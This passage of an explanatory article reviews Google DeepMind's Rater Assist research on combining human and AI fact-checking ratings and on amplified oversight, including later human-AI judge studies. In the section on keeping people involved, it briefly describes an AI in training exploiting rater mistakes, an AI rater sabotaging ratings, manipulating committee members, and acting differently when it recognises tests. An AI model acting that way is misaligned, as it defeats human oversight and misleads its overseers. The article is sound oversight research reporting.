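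Shah and colleagues give a partial reply in the paper, acknowledging that some reasons can't be verbalised and that oversight methods must somehow account for these. They claim only that oversight could work for systems moderately more capable than the overseer, and accept that it might not work for superintelligence. They also plan a second line of defence, including monitoring and restricted access, in case training produces a misaligned model anyway. Shah later told Wiblin that researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems and improve their methods as they go.

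On the proposed test, however, the paper's evidence supports the critic. It cites a 2024 study in which AI models debated about code before judges with no coding experience, with mostly negative results. The authors therefore had little evidence that debate works even across the modest gap between a program and a person who can't code, let alone the larger gap they are worried about. Still, one study with the models of that time doesn't show that the approach is hopeless.

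### What the author lists show

The 2025 paper gives much less detail about Greig's role than the Sparrow paper does. It marks 23 of its 30 authors as core contributors, including Greig, and lists them alphabetically by first name without stating what each did. Four of the 23 were members of Rater Assist: Greig, Bridgers, Jain and Mikulik. Greig most likely contributed to the passage on human-AI complementarity, since it covers that group's subject, but this is an inference.

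The acknowledgements thank ten people by name for comments on a draft, and Greig is the only one of them who is also an author. Perhaps Greig reviewed an early version, later took on a larger role, and stayed in the acknowledgements by accident.

Authorship is weaker evidence of personal views, because people can help to write a company's position without agreeing with all of it. A Google spokesperson described the document to Nolan as "our position paper". The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), lists four authors, and Greig is not one of them. When Samuel Albanie, another co-author of the paper, appeared on the podcast AXRP (2025), the host listed Albanie's own thinking about safety as a separate topic from the paper's approach.

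Greig's earlier writing shows that Critch and Krueger's scenarios of many interacting AI systems interested him in 2021. Shah and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger but classify most such dangers as structural risks and leave them out of the plan. Greig may have changed priorities by 2025, or he may have still cared about those dangers while working on the problem the team had chosen.

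## The Rater Assist team and its fact-checking experiments

On the Rater Assist team, Greig worked on how to combine human and AI judgements so that the result is more accurate than either alone, which is one part of amplified oversight. The team used fact-checking as its test case.

Greig, Bridgers, Jain and Rohin Shah introduced this research in a December 2024 post on the Alignment Forum. Shah was not one of the team's six members.

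All six members co-wrote the October 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues. Jain and Bridgers are equal first authors, Janzer, Greig and Teh are equal second authors listed in random order, and Mikulik is listed last. Neither document specifies which parts Greig worked on. In the acknowledgements, the six thank Geoffrey Irving, the former head of Scalable Alignment, and Jonathan Uesato for leading the team's research, and credit Uesato with the engineering that the later work built on. Irving may have left before Greig joined the team.

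### The sentences and the raters

In her 2024 talk, Bridgers gave three reasons for choosing fact-checking: chatbots get facts wrong, people find it hard to check them, and factual questions have more objective answers than questions about which reply is better. The last reason matters because measuring whether an assistant makes raters more accurate requires knowing the correct answers.

The team collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues give an example in which the rater has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" in an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

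The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and then judged the whole sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

To measure the AI's confidence, the team ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out any badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and

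confidence = results giving the most common verdict ÷ all valid results

For example, if 30 of 33 results call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.91, and if 19 do, it is 0.58. The confidence could not fall below 0.5 because the AI chose between only two verdicts.

The human raters came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. They had passed a general competence filter but were not professional fact-checkers. After a short tutorial and a quiz, they spent the rest of an hour checking sentences, and could search the web. In the first experiment, about five people rated each sentence without help from the AI.

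### Why routing by confidence beat both

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the average person on 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among the people who rated each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, but the AI is ahead either way.)

The team then tried hybridisation. It accepted the AI's rating whenever the confidence was above 0.62 and used the human vote for the rest. This sent 280 sentences to people and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Converting the published percentages into approximate numbers of correct ratings shows where the gain came from:

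| Rater | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 (92%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People alone | 200 (71.3%) | 1,346 (82%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |
| Hybrid | 200, from people | 1,513, from the AI | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were worse than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell much less on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. The hybrid used the better rater for each group of sentences and got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone.

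The hybrid only beats the AI alone if people are more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence is low. If people had scored 55% on those 280 sentences, the hybrid would have got about 1,667 right, fewer than the AI alone.

The gain was small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The main weakness is that the team chose the threshold of 0.62 and measured the gain on the same sentences, without testing it on new ones. This tends to overstate the gain, but a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

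### What the assistant should show

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people with sentences where its confidence was low. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping.

The team ran ten versions of the task at about the same time, each with different participants. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw an AI-generated debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

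Only one version clearly beat working alone. Raters who saw just the search results and the selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. Search results without selected evidence gave 68.7%, and debate gave 64.9%. (These are averages for individual raters, because there were too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote.)

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right explains the result:

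| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is derived from the other numbers in its row and was not published. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than a coin toss when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Raters shown only search results and evidence improved when the AI was right and did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

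This is probably because evidence can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees the quotation but not the AI's verdict still has to decide what it proves.

Raters over-relied on the AI even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that its output could be misleading, and labelled each verdict as a prediction that could be wrong. In a separate experiment, the team promised to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still deferred to it when it was wrong. Every version of the assistant also made raters slower.

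The debate result is weak evidence against debate in general. The team had not trained its model to argue both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and they may have ignored it.

The advantage of showing only evidence may be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.023 would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but the team compared nine kinds of assistance with the unassisted group. Even if none had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large could be almost one in five. The evidence that verdicts and reasoning mislead people is much stronger, with p-values below 0.001.

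### The effect of practice

The team repeated the evidence-only experiment with enough people for a majority vote, to find out how much the assistant could add to the hybrid. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The assisted hybrid reached 91.3% on the full set, two percentage points above the unassisted hybrid.

Not all of those two points came from the assistant. The unassisted ratings were from the start of the project, whereas the assisted experiment was open to people from all the earlier ones, so some had already had practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the high score.

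A later experiment suggests that practice mattered a lot. The team again let experienced raters take part, but this time also collected new unassisted ratings. The average unassisted rater was now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The unassisted hybrid scored 90.3% and the evidence-assisted hybrid 90.5%, so the assistant added almost nothing. Showing raters everything, including the confidence score, lowered the hybrid's score to 88.9%.

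The evidence is stronger for hybridisation than for assistance, because hybridisation beat the AI alone with both new and more practised raters. Evidence-only assistance seems to have helped mainly beginners. The team suggested that future assistants might try to teach raters, so that the raters keep improving.

### Why keep people involved?

According to the December 2024 post, people will still have something to add as AI raters improve, because people and AI have different strengths and people are the source of information about human values. Jain and colleagues build on the point about different strengths, arguing that a team of people and AI may be harder to fool. A model in training tends to find and exploit its rater's mistakes, and it would have more trouble finding mistakes that both people and an AI rater miss.

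Their third reason is that an advanced AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience in deciding whom to trust and limiting the damage when they misjudge someone.

The commenter who objected to the post wanted an AI to predict a committee's decision instead of convening one. The commenter added that this could even be safer, because the AI would have more opportunity to manipulate the members of a real committee.

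Bridgers replied for the authors that people would need to check whether the predictions were accurate. She accepted that people could do much less if tests showed the AI had learned their values well. Some checks would have to continue, because values change and a system can drift away from them. She was also wary of "AI paternalism", in which developers assume the AI knows best and ignore people who disagree.

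In this exchange, Bridgers and her co-authors make the stronger argument, that some human checks are needed. But they also warned that an AI might recognise when people are testing it and behave differently afterwards. That makes human checks less reassuring, because such an AI could pass them as easily as automated ones.

### Jain's departure and Sampura Research

Jain had joined the laboratory's safety team in 2023, after working on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), the modest advantage over AI alone discouraged some members of the team. Jain thought they had much more to explore, but his colleagues disagreed and he left the team. Bloomberg did not name the discouraged members, and nothing else indicates whether Greig was one of them.

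The article dates the team's paper to 2024, but Jain and colleagues submitted it on 30 October 2025. The disagreement may therefore have happened well before the paper appeared, around the time of the Alignment Forum post.

Jain continued the research in his own time and paid for some of the computing himself. He left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, who had also worked at Google. By August they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They plan to build a "judge" that combines people and AI to detect unsafe behaviour, and to publish a leaderboard comparing it with AI-only and human-only judges.

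Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, questioned the value of general benchmarks like this. She pointed out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose, and she wanted similarly specific tests for AI. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but don't want to assume so from the start.

### Results on other tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach unusually well, because raters can look things up and the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Jain then tested other tasks with new collaborators. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering facts, expert knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. Jain was the lead author, and Greig was not involved.

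The gain almost disappeared on the test questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's advantage over GPT-5-mini was about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy above about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tests it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

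Assistance had mixed results. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points when the AI was right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. A second method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This did not help them detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

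The second follow-up, led by Jain at Sampura Research, used tasks closer to real safety work, such as spotting dangerous plans by AI agents. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. This time people and AI did almost equally well: the human vote scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. They also made different mistakes, so perfect routing between them would have scored 78.0%.

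Real routing achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the hybrids were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

Assistance also made people worse at catching the AI's errors. When Sonnet was wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without assistance, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from it. The researchers had shuffled the candidates and hidden the AI's confidence to discourage deference. On one set of unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with assistance.

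One result does support keeping people involved. People's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). At least with these models, a second AI is therefore a poorer substitute for a person than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Greig's team had found that raters were helped most by seeing search results and evidence without a verdict, but neither follow-up tested this approach. Shi and colleagues call it a promising starting point for future research. Their own assistants could not search the web, and on a set of factual questions, showing people the three candidate answers lowered their accuracy by 26 points.
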